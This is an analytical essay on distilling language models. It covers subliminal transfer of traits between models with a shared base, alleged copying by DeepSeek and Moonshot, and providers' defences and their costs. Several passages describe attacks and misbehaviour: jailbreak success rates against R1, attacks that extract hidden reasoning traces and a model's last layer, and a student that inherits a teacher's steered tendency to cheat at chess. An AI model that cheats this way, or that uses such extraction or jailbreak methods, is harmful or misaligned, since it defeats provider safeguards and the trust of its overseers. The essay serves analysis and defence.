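Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal, so none is reinforced.

The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. V3-Base began at 15.6% on AIME. At that rate, if all the problems were equally hard, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success. After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero reached 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats an earlier figure of 71.0%.) Its attempts grew longer during training, and it began to reconsider its steps without being given examples of this.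 It also mixed English and Chinese in ways that made its reasoning hard to read.

DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero is imperfect evidence. The company says it pre-trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the training data included plenty of reasoning, some of it from another company's AI. As a check, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The Qwen model's AIME score reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that a model can develop such reasoning without traces from a reasoning model, though 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

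The problem is worse for later attempts. Beren Millidge notes that Microsoft made a point of developing a model's reasoning from scratch, but he doubts that it removed every reasoning trace from the training data, since such traces are now all over the internet.

The case for a real transfer of skill is that copied examples improved a student more than its own practice did. DeepSeek gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it reached 47.0% on AIME, while a student of the same size trained on R1's examples scored 72.6%. On programming problems the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. If fine-tuning only switched on an existing ability, that much reinforcement learning should have come closer. DeepSeek also reports that its early reinforcement learning runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, whereas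 a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 55.5%.

The size of current datasets also suggests that students gain ability as well as manner. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) describes data recipes for reasoning models, and by Lambert's count its third dataset has over a thousand times as many prompts as s1. Developers would have little reason to pay for so many if a thousand were enough. In the Qwen team's experiment with on-policy distillation, the student solved some problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning brought no such gain. The student might already have been able to solve those problems occasionally, but too rarely for a user to notice.

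The evidence suggests that a strong base model already has most of the skills it needs and that a teacher shows it how to combine them. s1 made about half of the improvement from 26.7% to 72.6% with one eight-hundredth as many examples as R1's student. The comparison is rough, since the two had different teachers and DeepSeek started from a base model rather than the instruction-tuned one. But it implies that the early gains take far fewer examples than the later ones. DeepSeek's training of R1 followed a similar course. A few thousand examples of readable reasoning brought V3-Base to 59.0% on AIME, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%.

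A company that wants to keep its model's abilities private will therefore find it hard to keep rivals from gaining the first half of the improvement. A rival with a good base model needs only a thousand traces to achieve it, too few to stand out among a provider's ordinary traffic, and could probably achieve it without them.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A student can also acquire traits that its developer never meant to copy. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the sequences. The student's preference for owls rose substantially. Students also picked up a harmful disposition this way, both from numbers and from reasoning traces that the researchers had filtered to keep only correct and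 harmless ones.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a further test with two open models. Numbers from an OLMo teacher did not pass on a liking for cats, dogs or tigers to a Qwen student, which named each of these animals less often than before.

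Cloud and colleagues prove that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount d. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

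s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · s = η |Jd|²

which can never be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student moves in the teacher's direction unless the two models' outputs already agree, and the owl preference can come along with everything else. If the student has a different base model, it has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

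The first experiments used only simple traits, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, according to Nature Asia. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) later tested skills in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then took a student built on the same base model and fine-tuned it on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. When the answers came from the original model, accuracy was 26.6%.

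The other task could not have appeared in any model's pre-training. The researchers generated a small random neural network and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the network's four whole-number outputs from its four whole-number inputs. The teacher reached an R² of 0.92, meaning that its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. The student then trained on 250,000 word lists and 10,000 ordinary answers from the teacher, none of which contained digits.

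| Predictions from | R² |
|---|---|
| The teacher | 0.92 |
| The student, trained on the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens and their probabilities | 0.38 |
| A simple linear formula fitted to the examples | 0.27 |
| The student, trained on the teacher's text alone | 0.00 |

The student with access to probabilities learned part of a new skill from word lists. The student that saw only text learned to answer with four whole numbers, but its numbers were no better than always guessing the average. Text alone was enough to strengthen a skill the model already had weakly, but not to pass on a new one. The two tasks differ in other ways too, and two more random networks gave weaker effects, so this only hints at a general rule. The student was also trained on text unrelated to the skill, whereas someone trying to copy a skill would ask the teacher to use it.

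In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is robust. Most of these students were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. They found that the transfer of animal preferences was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. A Qwen student that had picked up a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the prompt opened with the same words as in training, and in 12.9% when the opening was blank. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers.

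Dubiński and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA, so their results do not answer this objection. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, but it covers only a single tiny step and does not establish how much of a trait survives a full training run. Nief and colleagues tested small open models and could not check what happens inside OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results.

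A rival that trains its own base model on Claude's answers, such as a Chinese company, should not pick up Claude's hidden traits, good or bad. The risk is greater for a company that trains its models on one another, as Xiaomi does when it merges specialists derived from the same model. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher into cheating at a chess task, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

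### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards. This seems to conflict with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that student models gave less toxic answers to provocative prompts the more ChatGPT text they trained on, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. This suggests that a developer with a good base model can avoid the expense of collecting its own data on safe behaviour.

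Both can be right, because they concern different kinds of copying. The ChatGPT conversations were a broad sample of everyday use and included refusals. The extraction campaigns that Anthropic describes asked mainly for reasoning, programming and tool use. Responses to such requests contain few refusals, and whoever is copying the model can easily delete those. Hidden traits do not appear to pass between different base models, so a student whose base model differs from its teacher's will learn to refuse only if its training text includes examples of refusals.

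Gudibande and colleagues also measured how the students behaved by default, but not whether a determined user could get round their refusals. A model that usually refuses harmful requests may still answer them when a user pushes harder. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of ordinary test questions and 85.9% of questions that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. With a separate risk-control system switched on, the figures were 8.5% and 4.3%. Providers run that kind of system outside the model, so a student can't learn it from the model's answers.

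If the developer publishes the student's weights, anyone can also fine-tune the refusals away, as DeepSeek warns about its own models. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for the campaigns it describes, but it is a prediction. A proper test would compare a student's refusals with its teacher's under the same jailbreaks.

### The alleged teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3

The laboratory results show what a student can gain, but claims about real models also depend on which teacher a developer used and when. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

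| Model on the list | Release | Before the first R1? | Before the R1 update of 28 May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
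| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | No |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", neither of which is the name of an OpenAI product. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

The later versions explain some of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, R1 in May and V3 again several times that year, ending with V3.2 in December. Every model on the list came out before V3.2, so the list could be accurate if "V3" covers the whole series. It still conflicts with the agencies' end date of mid-2025, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after that. The agencies may have merged evidence from several campaigns into one list, or given the wrong end date.

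The list gives very little evidence that the first R1, which started the argument over Chinese copying, gained its ability from the models on it. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were on sale in time, and none of them is a reasoning model. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems and R1 solved 79.8%, so R1 cannot have got its mathematical ability by copying GPT-4o's. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had been available since September 2024, but it is not on the list, and OpenAI hid its reasoning steps.

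GPT-4o could still have helped with ordinary writing and conversation. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pre-training, but that statement does not cover fine-tuning.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

According to a Reuters story in TechCentral, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July 2026 that the government had information indicating that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform for the purpose and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Two months later the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Neither statement included the amount of data or the underlying evidence. China's commerce ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis.

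Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. The company was denying that distillation explains the model's performance, but it did not rule out having collected Claude's answers and used some of them.

Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3 as a teacher, though it could help Moonshot's later models. He places distillation early in a model's further training, and Moonshot released K3 in July 2026. Anthropic counted more than 23 million exchanges with Moonshot between May and July, so Moonshot collected much of this data when K3 must have been nearly finished, and perhaps some after its release.

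Given the dates, Fable 5 could still have contributed late, for instance through a final round of fine-tuning, and older models could have contributed earlier. The agencies say that Moonshot distilled Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to the company by February 2026. That left Moonshot months to use the answers. It is quite possible that K3 learned from these older Claude models and gained little or nothing from Fable 5.

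### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

If copying matters, Chinese developers should slow down when copying becomes harder. Reuters reported that this had begun in late November 2026, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Another source said such safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had turned to models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so hard to copy.

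This is evidence against the strongest form of the view that copying hardly matters. Millidge predicted in June that an end to distillation would not "hamper" Chinese companies "massively", and said that they use it mainly because it is cheaper than paying human experts. But if a teacher model were easy to replace, neither company should have had much trouble. Moonshot's search for other American models suggests that it still found them useful as teachers.

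But the report relies on anonymous sources, who did not say how much of the delay came from the safeguards. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in the same week as the report. Developers often miss their targets when they build a model that much larger. A delay of a few months would also fit Millidge's prediction, since he never claimed that distillation was useless. Moonshot could switch to Google and Meta, so nobody has yet observed what happens when a Chinese developer loses access to every American model.

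The same report gives limits on chips as a second cause of delay. On 19 November a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule that month, especially as existing suppliers had 90 days to obtain licences. But one of Reuters' sources said it might push GLM-5.5 into 2027, and another said that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if the company lost all its overseas computing power. The Business Times gives mid-2027 as that source's estimate for Kimi K4. These longer delays are forecasts based on chip limits, so they are not evidence of the value of Claude's answers.

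Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that obstacles to distillation affect the training that follows pre-training, while limits on computing power affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. He therefore expects the effects of obstacles to distillation to appear sooner, and mostly in intermediate releases. If he is right, the better test of how much Chinese developers depend on copying is whether updates to their existing models slow down, since updates need much less computing power than a new base model.

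## Whether a provider can sell answers and withhold what trains a rival

If safeguards did slow Z.AI and Moonshot, it matters which ones worked and how they affected everyone else. A provider can hide its model's probabilities and reasoning, change the answers it gives to suspected copiers, close their accounts, or sue them. Most of these measures also make the service less useful to honest customers.

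### Hiding the probabilities

Log-probabilities turned out to reveal more than their providers intended. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The matrix W has a row for each token but only d columns. With 100,000 tokens and d = 4,096, every list of 100,000 logits the model can produce is a combination of the same 4,096 columns. Someone with enough complete lists can find d by counting how many are independent. They can then work out W, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the output.

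In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in API fees. They also determined the hidden dimension, d, of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated that model's d at about 4,096. They showed that a customer could reconstruct the model's full output distribution from the few log-probabilities the API returned. OpenAI and Google then restricted the API features that made such attacks practical.

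A model's last layer is not enough to run a copy of the model. Classic distillation needs the full distribution, but each reconstruction took many requests, so this was never an efficient way to train a student.

Since then, providers have stopped returning log-probabilities for many of their newest models. Developers had used them to see how sure a model was of a classification and to make soft preference labels. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that customers could also use the leaked information to notice when a provider had quietly changed its model. Withholding log-probabilities takes these uses away from customers and gives providers modest protection. In the cleanest comparison of text with logits, by Wang and colleagues, most student models scored only about three points lower when trained on text.

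### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have focused their defences on reasoning traces. OpenAI's September account describes a campaign that began at low volume on 1 July 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July, about four each. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

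The operators manipulated the models into reproducing hidden reasoning in readable form. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its stored conversations. Independent security researchers had reported related weaknesses, which OpenAI confirmed.

OpenAI did not say how many of the 16,000 requests worked. If one in 16 did, those two days would have yielded 1,000 traces, as many as Muennighoff and colleagues used to train s1. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, though it could not tell whether a single actor was behind all of it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

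OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. It trains its models to refuse attempts to extract their reasoning while still explaining their answers to people who ask. Classifiers check what customers send and what the model returns, including the data it passes to other software. GPT-6.2, released in November, also ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed account of the results. It reports that the success rate of attacks in internal tests fell from 54% to 0.2%. The six attacking models saw only what an outside user would see and adapted their methods to the responses.

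| What the attackers tried to extract | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for each trace. But an attacker can target whichever question is easier, which used to be the earlier one and is now the current one. For the easier target, the number of attempts per trace rose from about two to about 111, a factor of 60. Collecting 1,000 traces would therefore take about 111,000 attempts. That is few for a campaign the size of Alibaba's, to which Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges, but it would give OpenAI plenty of time to notice the accounts and close them.

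These averages can also be misleading because a copier who finds one method that works can repeat it until the provider blocks it, as the developer who tried 12,000 different requests on Claude did. A low average is therefore less reassuring if even one method still works well, though finding and blocking such methods within hours reduces this problem.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%. In The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company says its system has a false-positive rate below 0.1% and is roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons. Anthropic also restricts which accounts and models can reuse stored reasoning, and bans networks of accounts together, sometimes within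 two hours of a campaign starting.

These are the company's own figures. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that they come without an independent audit and count reasoning tokens extracted on Anthropic's own platform. Copiers may have moved to other providers, and the count probably also misses any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise.

Even if the figure is right, it measures how much data the copiers got, not how good their students became. A copier who wanted 1.2 million examples, the number in OpenThoughts 3, and got 90 to 99% fewer would still have between 12,000 and 120,000. With 1,000 examples, s1 improved about half as much as R1's student did with 800,000. But a company such as Moonshot already has a strong reasoning model and wants the later gains, which take far more data, so the cut could hurt it more than it would hurt a beginner.

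### What a student loses without the reasoning

OpenAI ran the most direct test of whether hidden reasoning is worth protecting. It trained one copy of a student model on the exact reasoning and another on what users see, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in widely used software, and on SEC-bench Pro, another security test. These are the students' scores when allowed the most computing power, about 520,000 weighted tokens.

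| Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The exact reasoning clearly helped. Before reinforcement learning, the student that saw only summaries could do almost nothing on SEC-bench Pro. But after a light round of reinforcement learning, it scored more than twice as high as the student that saw the exact reasoning had scored before that round. On ExploitBench, reinforcement learning raised the summary-only student's score by 12.3 points, more than the 6.4-point advantage that exact reasoning had given the other student at the start. This fits Lambert and Millidge's argument that much of the improvement comes from a student's own attempts.

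The ranking reversed with a smaller token budget. At about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Perhaps the latter had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

OpenAI plans to repeat the study with other students and training procedures. The experiment suggests that withholding the hidden text lowers these scores by perhaps a fifth to a quarter at the largest budget, from 38.4% to 30.6% and from 36.0% to 26.2%. It does not show that a student needs the hidden text to learn such skills. It also does not show how much the visible text contributed, because every student in the comparison saw some of the teacher's work.

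### What honest customers lose

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to follow what an agent is doing. The reasoning is not always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. A developer who sees it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important. Summaries preserve part of this warning, but the customer has to trust that they don't omit the relevant reasoning.

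The newer safeguards also affect how developers build their software. A program running a long task often shortens the conversation along the way, for example by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting long tool results. On OpenAI's new models, such a change makes the API discard all the reasoning that came after the edited message. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can lower the quality of the answer. OpenAI advises developers to add new messages at the end without rewriting earlier ones, and offers a tool that shortens conversations without losing the later reasoning. Anthropic has also required some developers to change their products.

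Even if a provider wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate requests, its mistakes could make up about half of all blocks, because extraction attempts are probably rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt and the classifier catches 95% of them. Out of a million requests, it correctly blocks 950 and wrongly blocks up to 999. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers may pay for answers they never receive. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for wrongly blocked requests, according to 日本時事新聞.

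Defences against distillation also lose providers revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic acknowledges turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. On Patel's figures, a trillion output tokens would be worth $25 million and might be enough to capture a leading model's capabilities, though some of the traffic Anthropic turned away was presumably input tokens, which are cheaper.

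### Changing the answers

A provider can send a suspected copier answers that make poor training data instead of refusing to respond. The US agencies' September advisory recommends targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Researchers have looked for changes that readers wouldn't notice but that would harm a student model trained on the answers.

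Yash Savani and colleagues proposed one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student and measures its loss, ℓ, on some of the teacher's text. If that stand-in took a training step of size η on a token x, its weights would move by η∇log p(x), and its loss would change by about

η ∇ℓ · ∇log p(x)

Tokens for which this is positive would make the student worse. To estimate the product cheaply, the provider moves the stand-in's weights θ a small distance ε in each direction along g = ∇ℓ and compares the probability of the token:

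Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ − εg)] / 2ε

The provider then adds λΔ(x) to the teacher's logit for each token before sampling. A larger λ harms the student more but also distorts the teacher's answer more.

Suppose the teacher could begin a sentence in two good ways, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, and the remaining 0.05 is shared among other openings. If λΔ is −0.4 for the first, +0.4 for the second and 0 for the rest, the probabilities become about 0.32, 0.64 and 0.05. The teacher now favours the second opening, which is just as good for the reader but slightly harms a student trained on it.

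The same shift does more harm where only one token is right. If the teacher gives the correct digit in a calculation a probability of 98% and a wrong one 2%, the same values of λΔ would raise the chance of the wrong digit to 4.3%. Over 20 such digits, the chance of a calculation without errors would fall from 67% to 41%. The provider can avoid this by reducing λ, but a lower λ also gives it less protection.

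Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, criticise this approach for degrading the text. The same objection applies to DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer to make the teacher's distribution differ as much as possible from a stand-in student's. Fang, Zhang and colleagues altered the logits instead, assuming that the provider exposes them.

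They begin by defining what a student can learn from logits beyond the correct next token. If X is the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the teacher's logits, they measure this by the conditional mutual information

I(X; Z | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | Z, Y)

where H is uncertainty. Two prompts may both lead to "21" but have different runners-up, and these reveal something about how the teacher read each prompt. If the logits revealed only the correct token, the quantity would be zero and classic distillation would be no better than training on hard labels.

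To reduce it, Fang and colleagues multiply the logits Z by a matrix M. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a full matrix would have 22.5 billion entries, so they train a much smaller correction with about 10 million. They train M to keep the correct token likely and to point a stand-in student's gradient away from the one the original logits would produce. By the end of training, the two gradients were about 102 degrees apart, so the altered logits pushed the stand-in slightly against the original gradient's direction.

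They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher on 500 difficult mathematics problems. The students trained on the correct solutions. In two of the columns below, the students also trained on the teacher's logits, using Hinton's form of distillation.

| Student's parameters | Solutions only | With original logits | With altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
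| 1.5 billion | 31.8% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 23.4% | 18.4% |

The altered logits lowered the largest student's score by 6.8 points, while the teacher's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, from 53.8% to 50.4%. But a copier who noticed the problem could ignore the logits and train on the solutions alone. Compared with that alternative, the defence lowers student scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points, which is less than the 3.4 points of accuracy the teacher's users lose.

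The trade-off was better on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, where the teacher's accuracy held up. Even there, the altered logits still helped the 3-billion-parameter student, which scored 71.7% with them and 68.4% without any logits. Providers of closed models have also mostly stopped returning useful probabilities, so few copiers have logits to train on anyway.

### Useful answers are usable labels

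A more basic problem with changing the text is that customers and copiers want the same thing. Someone who asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 needs the answer 21, and so does a developer training a student model. Code that passes a customer's tests is useful to both because it works. If a change is too small to bother the customer, the answer is still correct and a student can learn from it.

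A provider could make the damaging changes only in answers to suspected copiers. It would then depend on the same detection that it uses to block them, and mistakes would do more harm, because an honest customer who is blocked can rephrase the request or use another model, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it.

Copiers would also catch many deliberate errors, since developers already run code against tests and compare repeated answers. The errors that remain may do little harm, since s1 learned to reason from examples even though only 53.6% of them had correct answers. Antidistillation sampling does not rely on wrong answers, so it could survive such checks. However, its effect depends on the exact wording, so a copier could probably remove much of it by having another model rewrite the text before training.

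In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that its Fable 5 model would give less effective help with some requests related to developing AI, without telling the user. The methods included modifying the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It distinguished these interventions from its measures against distillation, which users could see. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

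Hiding the reasoning partly solves the problem, because most customers want the result more than the reasoning behind it. But the result also contains some of what a student model needs. A good explanation includes the steps of an argument, and an agent that edits files has to send every edit to the customer's computer. In OpenAI's experiment, the student that learned only from visible material still reached 26.2% and 30.6% after practice, on skills that OpenAI regards as dangerous enough to protect.

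### Can a provider stop its model from grading?

A copier who uses the teacher as a judge needs even less from it than one who uses it for answers. The provider is selling the verdict itself, which may be a single letter. Hiding the judge's probabilities makes little difference if the copier can use fixed labels of 60% and 40% instead, and hiding its reasoning doesn't make the verdict any less useful.

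Altering verdicts would not work well either. Suppose a careful judge would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and the provider secretly reverses one verdict in ten at random. The judge would then appear to prefer A 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A preference model trained on these verdicts would still score A above B, but by a smaller margin. A fully reliable verdict carries one bit of information and one with a 10% error rate carries 0.53, so the copier would need about twice as many verdicts, while a teacher who used the model to mark homework would get one mark in ten wrong.

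The better defence is to recognise who is asking. Thousands of rubric-grading requests in the same format form a distinctive pattern, and Anthropic says it identified DeepSeek's accounts partly through identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. But ordinary businesses also use models to grade large numbers of answers, such as when testing a customer-service chatbot. A copier also needs relatively few verdicts. The 182,831 comparisons behind *Constitutional AI* would come to about 12 each if divided among 15,000 users.

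OpenAI holds that one model can learn from another's judgements about which answers are better and why. Its revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers from using its models to grade, rank or select data, or to write training data or tasks, for a competing model. But its published extraction tests cover only hidden reasoning, not judgements.

### Conversations bought from others

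A rival can get a model's answers without asking the questions itself, because some resellers sell records of their customers' exchanges with the model. Programmers or students with real problems wrote these prompts, so their requests need not contain any pattern of extraction that a classifier could detect by reading one request at a time.

Hiding the reasoning still helps here, because the records contain only what the user saw. But real conversations have their own value because they contain the user corrections that Patel described.

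OpenAI has responded by restricting resale. Under its November policies, anyone who runs a service that connects third parties directly to OpenAI's models must first be reviewed and approved. A company that only builds a model into a feature of its own app does not need approval. The rules on competing models also cover people who collect material for someone else without training a model themselves. These restrictions close the obvious loophole of collecting training material through an intermediary, but they place some burden on small companies that offer customers a choice of several providers' models.

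The rule will mainly restrain companies that want to keep OpenAI's approval, since sellers in the grey market already use false identities. Providers also depend on the checks made by one another and by the cloud companies that offer their models, because a reseller can move to whichever company has the weakest checks. This is why Anthropic calls for cooperation across the industry. OpenAI shares signs of suspicious activity with other providers.

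After a rival has trained on a provider's text, the provider can look for traces of that text in the rival's model. One method is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the original model's word choices that the provider can test for later. Fang and colleagues note that such methods can help to establish where a model's training data came from but cannot prevent the copying. They are most useful where the provider can act on the evidence.

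### Contracts and courts

The main legal obstacle to copying a model is the contract that its customers accept. OpenAI's terms have long given customers the rights to the answers they receive but forbidden them to use those answers to develop competing models. These terms bind the customer who accepted them, but it is much less clear that they bind a company that later buys the answers from someone else.

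Copyright offers a provider little help. In 2025 a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so a provider would struggle to claim copyright in an answer its model wrote. OpenAI would face a further obstacle, because its terms pass any rights in an answer to the customer.

Trade-secret law looks more promising for protecting hidden reasoning, since providers try hard to keep it secret. But LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thinks trade-secret claims against distillation, as the companies describe it, are very unlikely to succeed under current law. In one recent lawsuit, the plaintiff claimed that a competitor had stolen trade secrets by jailbreaking a model. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before the court ruled on it.

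LawAI also rejects the idea that every breach of a provider's terms is theft, because the concept would then have no limit. It sees a stronger case where a copier uses false identities, misrepresents credentials or otherwise gets around limits on access, which could support a civil or criminal claim for computer fraud. The law would then punish the way the copier gained access, much as Lambert would, and not distillation itself. A company that openly paid for its account and trained on the answers would face at most a claim for breach of contract.

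Even a contract claim requires a provider willing to sue and a defendant it can reach. Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models suggests that the terms of service do not always deter even an American rival. A Chinese company with few American assets has less to fear from a US court. Providers can close its accounts without going to court, but they have to find those accounts first.

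### Accusations between governments

The US government has treated copying as a national security issue as well as a commercial dispute. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported on a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign to distil American models. He described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The memo came out in April 2026, five months before the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory.

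Sanctions could reach companies that American courts cannot. In November, OpenAI said it supported tighter controls on chip exports and legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities from American models. This suggests it thought existing powers were not enough. Such a law could make copying riskier for a company that needs American chips, investors or customers, though it would not make copying technically harder.

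It would also need a careful definition. A sanction based on OpenAI's broad definition of "adversarial distillation" could apply to a researcher who breaks a contract as well as to a company that runs thousands of fraudulent accounts. Attribution would also matter more, because a government that sanctions the wrong company on a provider's private evidence can do much more damage than a provider that bans an account by mistake and later restores it.

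China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory on 9 September. It denied the allegations and argued that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reports. The implied accusation of a double standard has some merit, because American developers train on Chinese open-weight models, Musk admitted to some copying between American companies, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

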